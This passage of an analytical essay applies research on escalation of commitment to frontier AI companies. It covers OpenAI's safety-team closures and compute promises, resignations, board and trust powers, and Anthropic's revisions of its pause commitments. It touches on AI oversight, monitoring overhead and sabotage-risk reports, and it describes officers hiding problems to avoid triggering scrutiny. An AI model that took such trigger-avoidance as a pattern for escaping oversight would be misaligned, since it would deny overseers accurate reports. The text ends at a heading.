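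The last sign is that people describe stopping as betrayal. In experiments by Dorison and colleagues, participants thought an executive who stopped had less integrity, so leaders have reason to fear the accusation and may use it themselves. An AI executive might tell staff that a pause would let down everyone who built the company. If she says instead that a pause would delay treatments for sick people, she may be right, and others can check how long the delay would be and what it would prevent. They can't check an appeal to loyalty in this way. Such an appeal is moderately strong evidence of escalation when it is the main answer to a proposal to slow down, though staff will hear it more often than the public will.

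### How do OpenAI's safety teams fit the list?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years and promised the effort "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date". It defined success as evidence and arguments that would convince machine learning and safety researchers. This was a good standard by Bowen's criteria because it had a deadline, July 2027, and judges from outside the company.

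The compute promise was much vaguer. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never learned how OpenAI would count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two for three years and the rest in the fourth. Six people familiar with the team said it never received close to 20%, and that leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

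OpenAI did not comment to Kahn, but the wording of the promise gives it some defense. It promised the compute to the problem, not to one team, and expected many teams to contribute. It also fixed the amount at 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. If its total compute then tripled every year, that amount would be less than 1% of the total after three years. On the loosest reading, OpenAI could still keep the promise by July 2027. But it appears never to have published how much compute it has delivered, and closing the team within the first year is hard to reconcile with a plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth.

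That happened in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other and OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work for much more powerful ones. Later that year, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as a person.

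In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven members had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the team "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission. OpenAI said that the members would do similar work elsewhere and that fast-moving companies reorganize routinely. This explanation is plausible. The team's job was to explain the mission, so critics who count it as a safety research group make the pattern look worse than it is.

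The changes that July directly affected safety research. Achiam resigned, and within days came news that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that this was the second such merger in under two years. Gizmodo quotes Mark Chen, the research chief, as explaining that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". Closer ties to research may well help with coordination, but the merger also put a person responsible for progress in charge of people who might need to delay it.

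The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, saying that its leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because in both, specialists handle the risks separately. The Next Web said that having the analysts close to the engineers was an advantage, but raised the concern that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

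OpenAI also used a stopping condition in August 2026. Its safety framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level, Fortune (2026) reported, and on August 7 the company decided that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the company's latest models. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until August 28. It also cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason, so the written condition may not have been decisive.

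OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 20% from 2023, which was a share of all the compute the company had secured.

| Sign | OpenAI, 2023–2026 | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Nearly there" arguments | Unknown | Requests for training runs are private |
| Bad news questioned more than good | Unknown | OpenAI acted on Astra before it was certain, but outsiders can't see which tests it repeats |
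| Success criteria changed after results | Unknown | Leaders changed the emphasis in 2024, and it is unclear whether the four-year goal still stands |
| Past spending given as a reason | Absent in public | OpenAI gave up a training run in September 2026 |
| Safety resources below promises | Present | Six sources told Kahn so, and OpenAI has not published a count |
| No stated condition for stopping | Absent for single models, present for scaling as a whole | The framework covers what a model can do, not whether the strategy is working |
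| Dissenters leave or fall silent | Present | Leike and others left, and exit terms discouraged criticism |
| Stopping described as betrayal | Absent in public | OpenAI calls for "a willingness to slow down" when protections fall short |

The two signs that are plainly present would also appear in a company that was short of chips and losing staff to rivals. They show that safety work lost out to other uses of the company's resources, at least in 2023 and 2024, but not that anyone was defending an earlier decision. The "absent" entries may also be unreliable, because companies choose their public words carefully. Two of the strongest signs, changed criteria and unequal retesting, are unknown, but a director could check for both in an afternoon.

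### How much does a resignation prove?

Leike wrote in May 2024 that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. According to Goldman (2024), he ended by telling the remaining employees he was counting on them to change the culture. In the reply that Kahn quotes, Altman and Brockman thanked him and did not directly dispute his complaint about compute.

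Leike's complaint that his team was short of compute is useful evidence because other people could confirm or deny it. Five of Kahn's sources supported it and said the shortage had worsened after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, in which case the boardroom fight would not explain the shortage well. Leike joined Anthropic later in the month he made the complaint. This gave him an interest in a rival's reputation, but it also suggests that he objected to how OpenAI was building frontier models, not to building them at all.

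Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in protest against AI companies more broadly. He said they are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he criticized both for focusing on beating each other (PBS, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep (2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

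Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic shortly before it went public, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. It doesn't show that he was right, and a warning about the whole industry is harder to check than a complaint about chips. Self-justification, if it operates at all in cases like this, can affect critics as easily as executives, because people who leave have also made a costly decision that they may want to justify. Nolan reported that Coxon spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters in November, and it would be hard for him now to conclude that he had overreacted.

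A few weeks before Coxon left Anthropic, the company said it did not need to slow down as OpenAI had (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in response that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The company later answered its critics by restating its general strategy.

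Hubinger's reply is valuable partly because the public seldom hears from employees who stay. Some may share a departing colleague's fears but think they can do more good inside the company, while others may think the colleague is wrong and see no reason to argue in public. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) describes a flood of messages inside the company after Coxon announced his departure. A board would learn more from knowing how many of those messages agreed with him than from the resignation itself.

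Exit agreements can also discourage former employees from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements let it take back former employees' vested shares if they criticized the company or acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. But an unenforced threat can still keep people quiet, so the silence of employees who left earlier is very weak evidence of what they thought.

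The number of safety staff who leave is a slightly useful warning sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI after losing trust in its leaders, estimated that its staff working on the safety of human-level AI fell from about 30 to about 16 in 2024, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Losing nearly half of a group in a year is more informative than any single departure, though it would be easier to interpret alongside the number of people who left comparable research teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that OpenAI lost several more safety and ethics leaders in 2026, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, but these departures add little evidence without their reasons for leaving.

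Outsiders can hear from employees before they quit. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, begin assessments inside the company. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for discussions with employees. If assessors choose whom to talk to and keep names private, they could learn whether complaints from people who left are common among current staff.

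### What should a board member ask each quarter?

Directors may have approved the decisions they are now supposed to review. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, counts only two of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on the board of the business it controls. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. Overlapping membership doesn't make a director biased, but it is a reason to want written answers that someone else can compare with last quarter's. Six questions would cover most of the list:

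1. Which of our success criteria or safety tests have we changed since last quarter, and had we seen the results when we changed them?
2. How many worrying test results did staff rerun or reinterpret, and how many reassuring ones?
3. How much compute did we promise to safety work, how much did it receive, and who refused the requests we turned down?
4. If we had inherited this company today, would we approve the next training run on its future costs and benefits alone?
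5. What result in the next three months would make us delay or stop, and who could order it without the chief executive's consent?
6. Who has left the safety teams or asked to move, what reasons did they give, and how many of the people still there agree with them?

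## Can training, new decision-makers or different accountability reduce escalation?

Directors who get worrying answers to those questions can try to improve the judgment of the people in charge, change what those people have to answer for, or give the decision to someone else.

### Training people to notice bias

An American intelligence research agency funded the best-known tests of training. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people either play a detective computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. Both explained three biases and how to counter them, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The game also gave players feedback on their choices. In the first experiment, 243 people finished the training and 196 of them took another test eight weeks later.

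The game cut bias scores by 46% immediately (*d* = 1.68) and by 35% after eight weeks (*d* = 1.11). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large. The video cut scores by 19% immediately (*d* = 0.69) and by 20% after eight weeks (*d* = 0.66). The effects on confirmation bias were smaller and faded more, from 1.09 to 0.58 for the game and from 0.38 to 0.26 for the video. In a second experiment, on three other biases, the overall effects after twelve weeks were 1.16 for the game and 1.07 for the video.

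Every participant received training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again, though practice can't explain why the game worked better than the video in the first experiment. The six biases did not include the sunk cost effect, and the tests consisted of written questions, so the experiments don't show that trained people give up failing projects any sooner.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, studied a decision closer to a real one. They offered the same game to business students in Paris, who also had to solve an unannounced class exercise based on the Challenger launch. In the exercise, each student ran a racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. Racing was the wrong choice, but students could see this clearly only if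 they compared the races with engine failures to the races without them, which the Challenger engineers had not done.

Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not, a reduction of 13 percentage points, or 19%. The paper's abstract gives 29%, which doesn't follow from these percentages. Of the 57 students who had played more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. This rate was not reliably higher than the rate among students who had played more recently, but with such a small group, the effect could have faded considerably without the difference being detectable.

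The students' schedules determined who had played first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The trained students scored higher on a short test of careful thinking, and 22 of the untrained students had signed up for a session but not come. To check, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who had played in the three days before or after the exercise. They found a larger gap, with 48.0% of trained students choosing to race against 72.7% of untrained students. The training probably helped, but most of the trained students in the full sample still chose to race, so a company could not rely on training as its main protection.

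### Changing how the choice looks

A lighter intervention changes only what people have in mind when they decide. Daniel Molden and Chin Ming Hui reported in 2011 that people put less money into poorly performing investments after thinking about growth and advancement than after thinking about safety and security or after no prompt. The proposed explanation is that people seeking gains notice other uses for the money, while people trying to avoid losses want to win back what they lost. Both studies used hypothetical financial decisions, and they provide little evidence about how long the mindset lasts in someone who works on the same project every day.

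An interest in gains can also lead people to persist, as it seemed to for some of the managers Nickel and colleagues studied. Thinking about growth could be a poor remedy for a company with a dangerous product if it leads people to give the danger less weight.

Another proposal is to present stopping a project as an action rather than a failure to act. People tend to want to act after bad news, and *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) tested whether they would prefer whichever option looked like action. The study used a version of the radar-blank plane story in which half of a $10 million budget had been spent. Some participants read that the project would close unless they authorized more money, while others read that the budget was already approved and the project would continue unless they ordered a halt.

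Across four experiments, people were more willing to continue when continuing, rather than stopping, required action (*d* = 0.37). In the first, with 82 students in Hong Kong, average willingness to continue was 57 out of 100 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping did. The later experiments, with American online participants, found smaller differences of 8 to 11 points.

The last two experiments also included a neutral version. In the third, willingness to continue averaged 50 when continuing was presented as the action, 39 when stopping was, and 42 in the neutral version. The difference between 39 and 42 could easily be chance, and the fourth experiment gave a similar result. The effect therefore came from presenting continuing as the action, since presenting stopping as the action did no better than neutral wording.

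This counts slightly against the common advice to make managers ask for money again at every stage, because that rule turns continuing into an action. But everyone in these experiments had to consider whether to continue, whichever wording they read. In a company, a project with an approved budget may run for a year without anyone asking whether it should continue, and that probably does more harm than a few points of extra enthusiasm at a review.

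### Judging the decision instead of the result

Process accountability means being judged on how one made a decision, and outcome accountability means being judged on how it turned out. The difference could matter a great deal to a manager whose project is failing. Suppose she will keep her job only if the project succeeds, and continuing gives it a 10% chance of success. She then has a reason to continue at the company's expense, because stopping guarantees that she loses her job. If her superiors instead judge only whether she weighed the evidence properly, she can stop the project and keep her job.

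Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies and found three most effective: making bad results less threatening to the person responsible, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project missed it, and judging people on their decision process. Judging them on outcomes tended to increase commitment. Having people write out the pros and cons of each option was not among the three most effective remedies.

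These results fit the self-justification account, since each successful remedy gives people less to defend or a way out that they have already accepted. They have shaped much of the later advice on escalation. But in 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not reproduce the effects of either kind of accountability. After finding no effect in an experiment that followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, they ran a second with stronger instructions and more participants, and again found none. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records this as the original study's only replication and classifies it as failed.

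The replication tested only accountability, so the evidence for minimum targets and less threatening results still comes largely from the original study. Bowen's experiments on decision criteria provide some separate support for minimum targets. One more test supports process accountability, though not strongly. In *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, Moser, Wolff and Soucek analyzed the decisions of 76 students who played a manager mentoring a trainee. The news about the trainee was mostly bad. At each of eight stages, the students could read items from his file and then keep, transfer or dismiss him.

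One group of students was told that a committee had picked the trainee, while the other two were told that they had picked him themselves. One of these two groups also expected to explain to an expert panel how it had reached its decisions. The students who were told they had picked him and did not expect to face the panel kept him longest. The effect of accountability was small and appeared mainly in the later stages. The statistical tests that supported it also included the group that had not picked the trainee, so they don't cleanly isolate the panel's effect.

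Students who expected questions were less likely to favor good news when they chose which items to open, mostly in the early stages. Later on, students in general leaned more toward good news. Moser and colleagues point out that a careful manager must stay with a project to learn more about it, but each stage she stays is another decision to continue that she may want to justify. If process accountability works at all, a company should therefore start asking about the process early, before managers have repeatedly decided to continue.

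### Replacing the decision-maker

Staw and Ross (1987) recommended that managers give the next decision to somebody else, who would have no earlier choice of their own to defend. They also recommended telling a competent manager whose project had failed that her original decision had been reasonable, so that she would feel less need to rescue the project. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested both ideas on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, using a scenario that the firm's management had helped to write.

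The employees imagined running a division that had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget to win a customer, whose order now seemed likely to go to a competitor. They could stop and save the remaining $40,000, or spend it for a 20% chance of earning back the full $100,000. Continuing was a bad bet because it would cost $40,000 and bring in $20,000 on average. Half read that they had approved the original budget, and the other half that a predecessor had. Half also read that the decision had shown good judgment, and the other half that it had shown poor judgment and might look like a disaster.

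| | Told the judgment was poor | Told the judgment was good |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved the budget themselves** | 9 of 29 continued (31%) | 21 of 31 continued (68%) |
| **Inherited it from a predecessor** | 15 of 30 continued (50%) | 11 of 28 continued (39%) |

Changing the manager made almost no difference across the two kinds of feedback combined, with 50% of those responsible continuing, compared with 45% of the successors. The change helped where the firm had reassured people, lowering the share who continued from 68% to 39%. Where the firm had blamed them, successors continued more often than those responsible (50% against 31%), though that gap could be due to chance.

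Reassurance had the opposite effect from the one Staw and Ross predicted, which is also hard to reconcile with Simonson and Staw's finding that less threatening results reduce commitment. A likely reason is that reassuring employees about their judgment also made them more confident in the project. Responsible employees who read that their judgment had been good thought that spending the remaining $40,000 was less risky. The wording of the options may also have contributed, because the reassured group chose between saving $40,000 and risking it, while the other group chose between accepting a $60,000 loss and gambling to avoid it. Perhaps a superior who wants to make it safe for a manager to stop a project should tell her, in the same conversation, that her job is secure and that the project is in serious trouble.

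Barton and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep the original managers and describe the disappointing results harshly. One experiment with an imaginary sales budget is too little evidence for that conclusion. Managers who know their superiors will call a setback a disaster have a reason not to report it, and the experiment could not show this because everyone received accurate figures.

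### What happens when banks change their chief executives?

Banks offer a better test, because they must regularly estimate how much of their lending has gone bad. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. After senior executives left, the banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Larger loss provisions and write-offs did not predict that executives would leave. This is one of the few quantitative studies of escalation in working companies, and its result matches what the responsibility effect predicts.

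Boards may still have replaced executives because they wanted a cleanup. Sarkar addresses this in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* by studying Indian banks whose chiefs had to leave at a fixed retirement age, whatever the bank's condition. The incoming chiefs set aside more for future bad loans and reduced lending. Sarkar rules out two local explanations, politically motivated lending and lending customers more money to repay old loans. The banks' share prices fell after the changes, perhaps because investors learned that the loans were worse than they had thought or found the new chiefs too cautious.

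Neither study shows that the newcomers judged the loans more accurately. Suppose a bank's loans will eventually lose 30 million and the old chief has set aside 10 million. A successor who raises this to 30 million is correcting a mistake. One who raises it to 50 million makes her predecessor look worse, and can report an extra 20 million of profit later when the losses turn out smaller than feared. In the data, both would look like a new chief admitting losses that the old one had not. An old chief may also have kept quiet about bad loans to avoid intervention by regulators, rather than because he had approved the loans himself.

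A newcomer can also stop too soon, as players who inherited bets sometimes did in Doerflinger and colleagues' card game. A company that changes managers halfway through every project will lose what the first managers knew.

The benefit may not last, either. The 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, which FORRT rates as mixed, found no evidence of "temporal stability" in the first of its two experiments. If self-justification causes escalation, the benefit should fade somewhat, because a new manager who approves another year of spending has her own decision to justify at the next review.

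The effect of replacing a chief executive also depends on the successor. Boards commonly appoint someone because she believes in the company's strategy. If a preference for the chosen course drives much of the persistence, as Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argued in *Preference-based escalation* (2009), appointing such a successor will be painful and change little.

### Successors who identify with their predecessors

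A successor with no prior opinion can take on someone else's commitment. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) gave 55 students a version of Staw's task in which an earlier participant had put $5 million into a division that then did badly. Some students first imagined what he had thought and felt when he made the choice, while others tried to judge the choice objectively. Those who imagined his perspective gave the failing division more of the next $10 million (*d* = 0.58).

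A second experiment, with 54 students, replaced the division with a disappointing employee. Students who had imagined a day from the hiring manager's perspective then recommended better pay and holidays for the person he had hired (*d* = 0.59). The third experiment used 33 economics students, who had presumably heard that sunk costs should not count. They wrote about working either with others or alone, in what they thought was an unrelated task. Those who had written about working with others invested more in a stranger's failed choice (*d* = 0.96) and felt worse about themselves after seeing how it had turned out.

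These experiments were very small, and the results of the first two only just reached statistical significance, which makes them less likely to replicate. None of the experiments included people who had made the first decision themselves, so they show only that a sympathetic successor escalates more than a detached one, not that she escalates as much as the original decision-maker. Gunia and colleagues recommend true outsiders as successors. But in most companies the natural successor is a deputy who has worked beside the departing leader for years, and she is likely to be less detached the more smoothly she takes over.

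A planned change of decision-maker can also affect what people initially propose. The American Accounting Association's *Does changing decision-makers in midstream inhibit initial cost underestimates for capital projects?* describes an experiment by Alexander Brüggen and Joan Luft with 84 business students. In each of seven rounds, two subordinates competed to have the same superior fund their projects. The subordinates privately knew roughly what their projects would cost and could report a lower figure. Halfway through each round, everyone learned the actual costs, and a superior decided whether to continue. Half of the subordinates knew that the superior who had funded them would make this decision, and the other half knew that someone new would.

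The new superiors were more skeptical. But subordinates who expected a new superior understated their costs by 5.22 experimental dollars on average, compared with 3.66 for the rest. If a new superior is likely to cancel the project anyway, a subordinate gains little later from an honest forecast, so it makes more sense to do whatever wins the money now. A typical project brought in about 100 dollars and cost about 80, so the additional understatement equaled roughly 8% of the profit.

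The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody had time to develop a reputation for honesty or dishonesty. The problem should be smaller in a company that compares each manager's forecasts with her results over several years. A company that has a separate committee decide whether projects continue would do well to keep such a record and share it with the people who approve new projects.

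### Who could stop a project at OpenAI?

None of these experiments or bank studies involved AI companies, but they suggest asking who at such a company can stop a project, whether those people chose it, and what would happen to them if they stopped it.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board looked close to ideal by these standards. It was the board of the nonprofit that owned the company, and it had full legal control and a duty to the mission, not to investors. Four of its six directors voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, technology executive Adam D'Angelo, policy researcher Helen Toner and entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Of the four, only Sutskever was a founder and an employee. The other three had joined the board later and held no shares in the company.

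A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But in May, Toner said that Altman had more than once given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dispute did indirectly concern safety, because directors can't judge when to stop unless they can trust what they are told about safety.

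The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, so employees could threaten to leave without much risk to themselves. Sutskever signed the employees' letter three days after voting for the dismissal and said he deeply regretted his part in it. When Altman returned, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed. Future directors will know that a similar decision could lose them their seats. The board had also explained itself in only a few vague sentences, and a specific reason might have kept more of the staff on its side.

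OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the business's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt even a model release that the company's own rules would allow. The committee's chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not on the business's board. The committee can stop one release without dismissing anyone, which is a more precise power than the old board had.

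The directors of OpenAI's foundation are not fully separate from its business. Most of the directors in place at the reorganization had joined during or after the 2023 crisis, so they had not chosen OpenAI's original strategy, but they had since approved its plans. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. A director on both boards may approve a model's budget in one meeting and judge in another whether the model is safe to release. Staw and Ross advised against this arrangement. Whether it biases anyone at OpenAI is unknown, and a director who knows the budget may also ask better questions.

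### Who could stop a project at Anthropic?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust separates the roles further. Its trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors, although Anthropic picked the first group. They can't halt a training run themselves, but even after the share sale they can appoint a majority of the board, which can overrule or replace the chief executive.

The trustees did not found Anthropic and would lose no money if it stopped training models. Based on the responsibility effect, they are better placed to stop than the founders are. But they may well share the founders' outlook, since someone who thought Anthropic should not exist would be very unlikely to accept the position. Studies by Gunia and colleagues and by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues give some reason to think that shared identity or opinions could matter as much as who made the first decision,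 but their evidence comes from small investment tasks and similar exercises.

If the trustees' directors did overrule management, the founders and shareholders could still dissolve the trust. All seven co-founders would have to agree, so any one of them who sided with the trustees could prevent this. If each had an 80% chance of voting to dissolve the trust and they decided independently, all seven would agree only 21% of the time. But they have worked together for years and would talk to each other first, so the true figure would be closer to 80%. Shareholders might also hesitate, since dissolving a safety body during a safety dispute would bring bad publicity.

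| | Who can stop a project | Did they choose it? | What could happen to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Nonprofit board, with full legal control | One founder among the four who acted, while the others joined later | Three of the four lost their seats |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | Foundation's safety committee for releases, foundation's board for everything else | Mostly not the original strategy, but many approve current plans | Other directors could vote them off, or staff could revolt |
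| Anthropic, since November 2026 | Board, with a majority that the trust can appoint | Trustees did not, but founders did | Founders and shareholders could dissolve the trust |

The table leaves out the chief executives, who can stop a project more easily than anyone else. The leaders who had set the two companies' course were still in charge during the pauses and delays of 2026, so a halt of a few weeks evidently doesn't require a new leader. The same leaders, their staff and their shareholders would lose far more from a year's halt, and the committee and the trust might then have to act against management, which neither appears to have done in public yet. In 2023 the staff's threat to leave was enough to defeat a board with no such limits on its authority, and Anthropic's employees now have more money at stake than OpenAI's did then.

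## Do commitments to stop made in advance hold?

A committee that has to overrule management during a crisis will face pressure from everyone who wants to continue. A company can instead decide beforehand what would make it stop, when nobody yet has a bad result to explain. Bowen's work on decision criteria and Simonson and Staw's work on minimum targets give this idea some support. Frontier AI companies adopted it in 2023 with if-then commitments, which tie safeguards or delays to what a model can do.

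### Budgets and if-then plans

The psychologist Chip Heath argued in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995) that people often set a mental budget for a project and compare their spending with it. In his experiments, people tended to stop once they had used up the budget. They escalated mainly when they had not set one or could not easily track their costs.

A budget can also make people stop too soon. Take the project that has cost 90 million, needs another 10 million and will be worth 12 million when finished. If its managers had set a limit of 95 million and kept to it, they would give up a gain of 2 million. Heath found that people made this kind of mistake, refusing a worthwhile payment because it would have taken them over budget.

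People also seem to keep to their limits less well when they are competing against someone, as Heath's participants were not. Bidders for Chicago's fiberglass cows bid more than they had planned to pay, and setting a limit beforehand did not restrain the students in Hafenbrädl and Woike's auctions.

An if-then plan links a particular event to a particular response, so the person doesn't have to decide again when the event occurs. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen tested such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (2007). Some participants only had the goal of always using the best strategy. Others also planned to switch strategies if they received disappointing feedback, and they were more likely to give up a failing strategy. Still others planned to respond to disappointing feedback by thinking about how the strategy had been going. They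 took account of signs that it had recently begun to work, while those who had planned to switch largely did not.

Two later papers also support planning to think. In *Planning to Deliberate Thoroughly* (2017), Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer found that people with an if-then plan to deliberate adjusted their decisions more to new information. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) found that groups in charge of a faltering project escalated less if they had planned to take the view of a neutral observer than if they only had the goal of deciding well.

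Managers who plan to quit when a trigger is met make the whole decision when they write the plan, so the trigger has to capture everything that matters. If they plan to deliberate at that point instead, they can use what they have learned since. Suppose the trigger is met for ten projects, of which six are failing and four are recovering. Managers who always quit will be right about six of them, while managers who deliberate and judge 80% of each kind correctly will be right about eight.

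But suppose the managers chose these projects themselves and want them to survive, so they recognize every recovery but only a third of the failures. They would judge six projects correctly, as many as if they had always quit, but they would continue four failing projects instead of abandoning four good ones. Planning to deliberate is better than always quitting only if the people deliberating are reasonably fair, or if stopping a good project is worse than continuing a bad one. Participants in these experiments had little to defend, so the results may overstate the benefits of deliberation.

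### Loan officers who avoided the trigger

The person who judges whether the trigger has been met may also have a reason to say it hasn't. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found this in *Banking on Commitment*, a study of how a bank's loan officers rated the risk of their business borrowers. When an officer downgraded a borrower far enough, the bank monitored the loan more closely or gave it to a different officer. The bank meant these steps to stop officers from standing by troubled borrowers.

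Closer monitoring and changing the officer both reduced escalation. But some officers, anticipating these steps, avoided giving a rating that would trigger them, so borrowers who should have received extra attention kept ratings that looked safe. The researchers called this intervention avoidance, which means not reporting that a threshold has been crossed because doing so would bring outside scrutiny or loss of control.

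Suppose, for example, that a bank has 100 troubled loans. It will lose $400,000 on each if it does nothing, $300,000 if it intervenes, and $500,000 if an officer hides the trouble, because it will keep lending to a borrower it thinks is sound. Without a rule requiring it to intervene, the bank loses $40 million. With the rule, it loses $30 million if officers report every troubled loan, but $40 million if they hide half of them. If they hide more than half, the rule leaves the bank worse off, even though each intervention saves $100,000.

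An officer may also have good reasons to avoid a downgrade, such as knowing things about a borrower that the accounts don't show, or fearing that the downgrade itself would cause a default. The study covers only one bank, which did not choose at random which loans to monitor or transfer. Still, it covers experienced professionals with real money at stake, and it shows that a remedy can work when people use it but also lead them to hide the cases that need it most.

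### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, on September 19, 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the levels that biology laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place.

The promise always had an exception, set out in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to any case in which another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but if it did, it would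 also invest in persuading the American government to act.

Anthropic made smaller changes too. In a log of its revisions, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one set of tests three days late in the first year. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that this would prevent rushed work. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Protecting against its own senior engineers may well have been unrealistic, but the timing shows how a company can meet a standard partly by revising it.

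By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the ability to do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, it issued version 3.0 of the policy, which removed the threshold.

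Version 3.0 also dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. But protection against theft by the most capable governments became a recommendation, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. The company also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that are "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

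Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will match them. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic most fears and the one where its argument for staying at the frontier matters most.

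### Why Anthropic changed it

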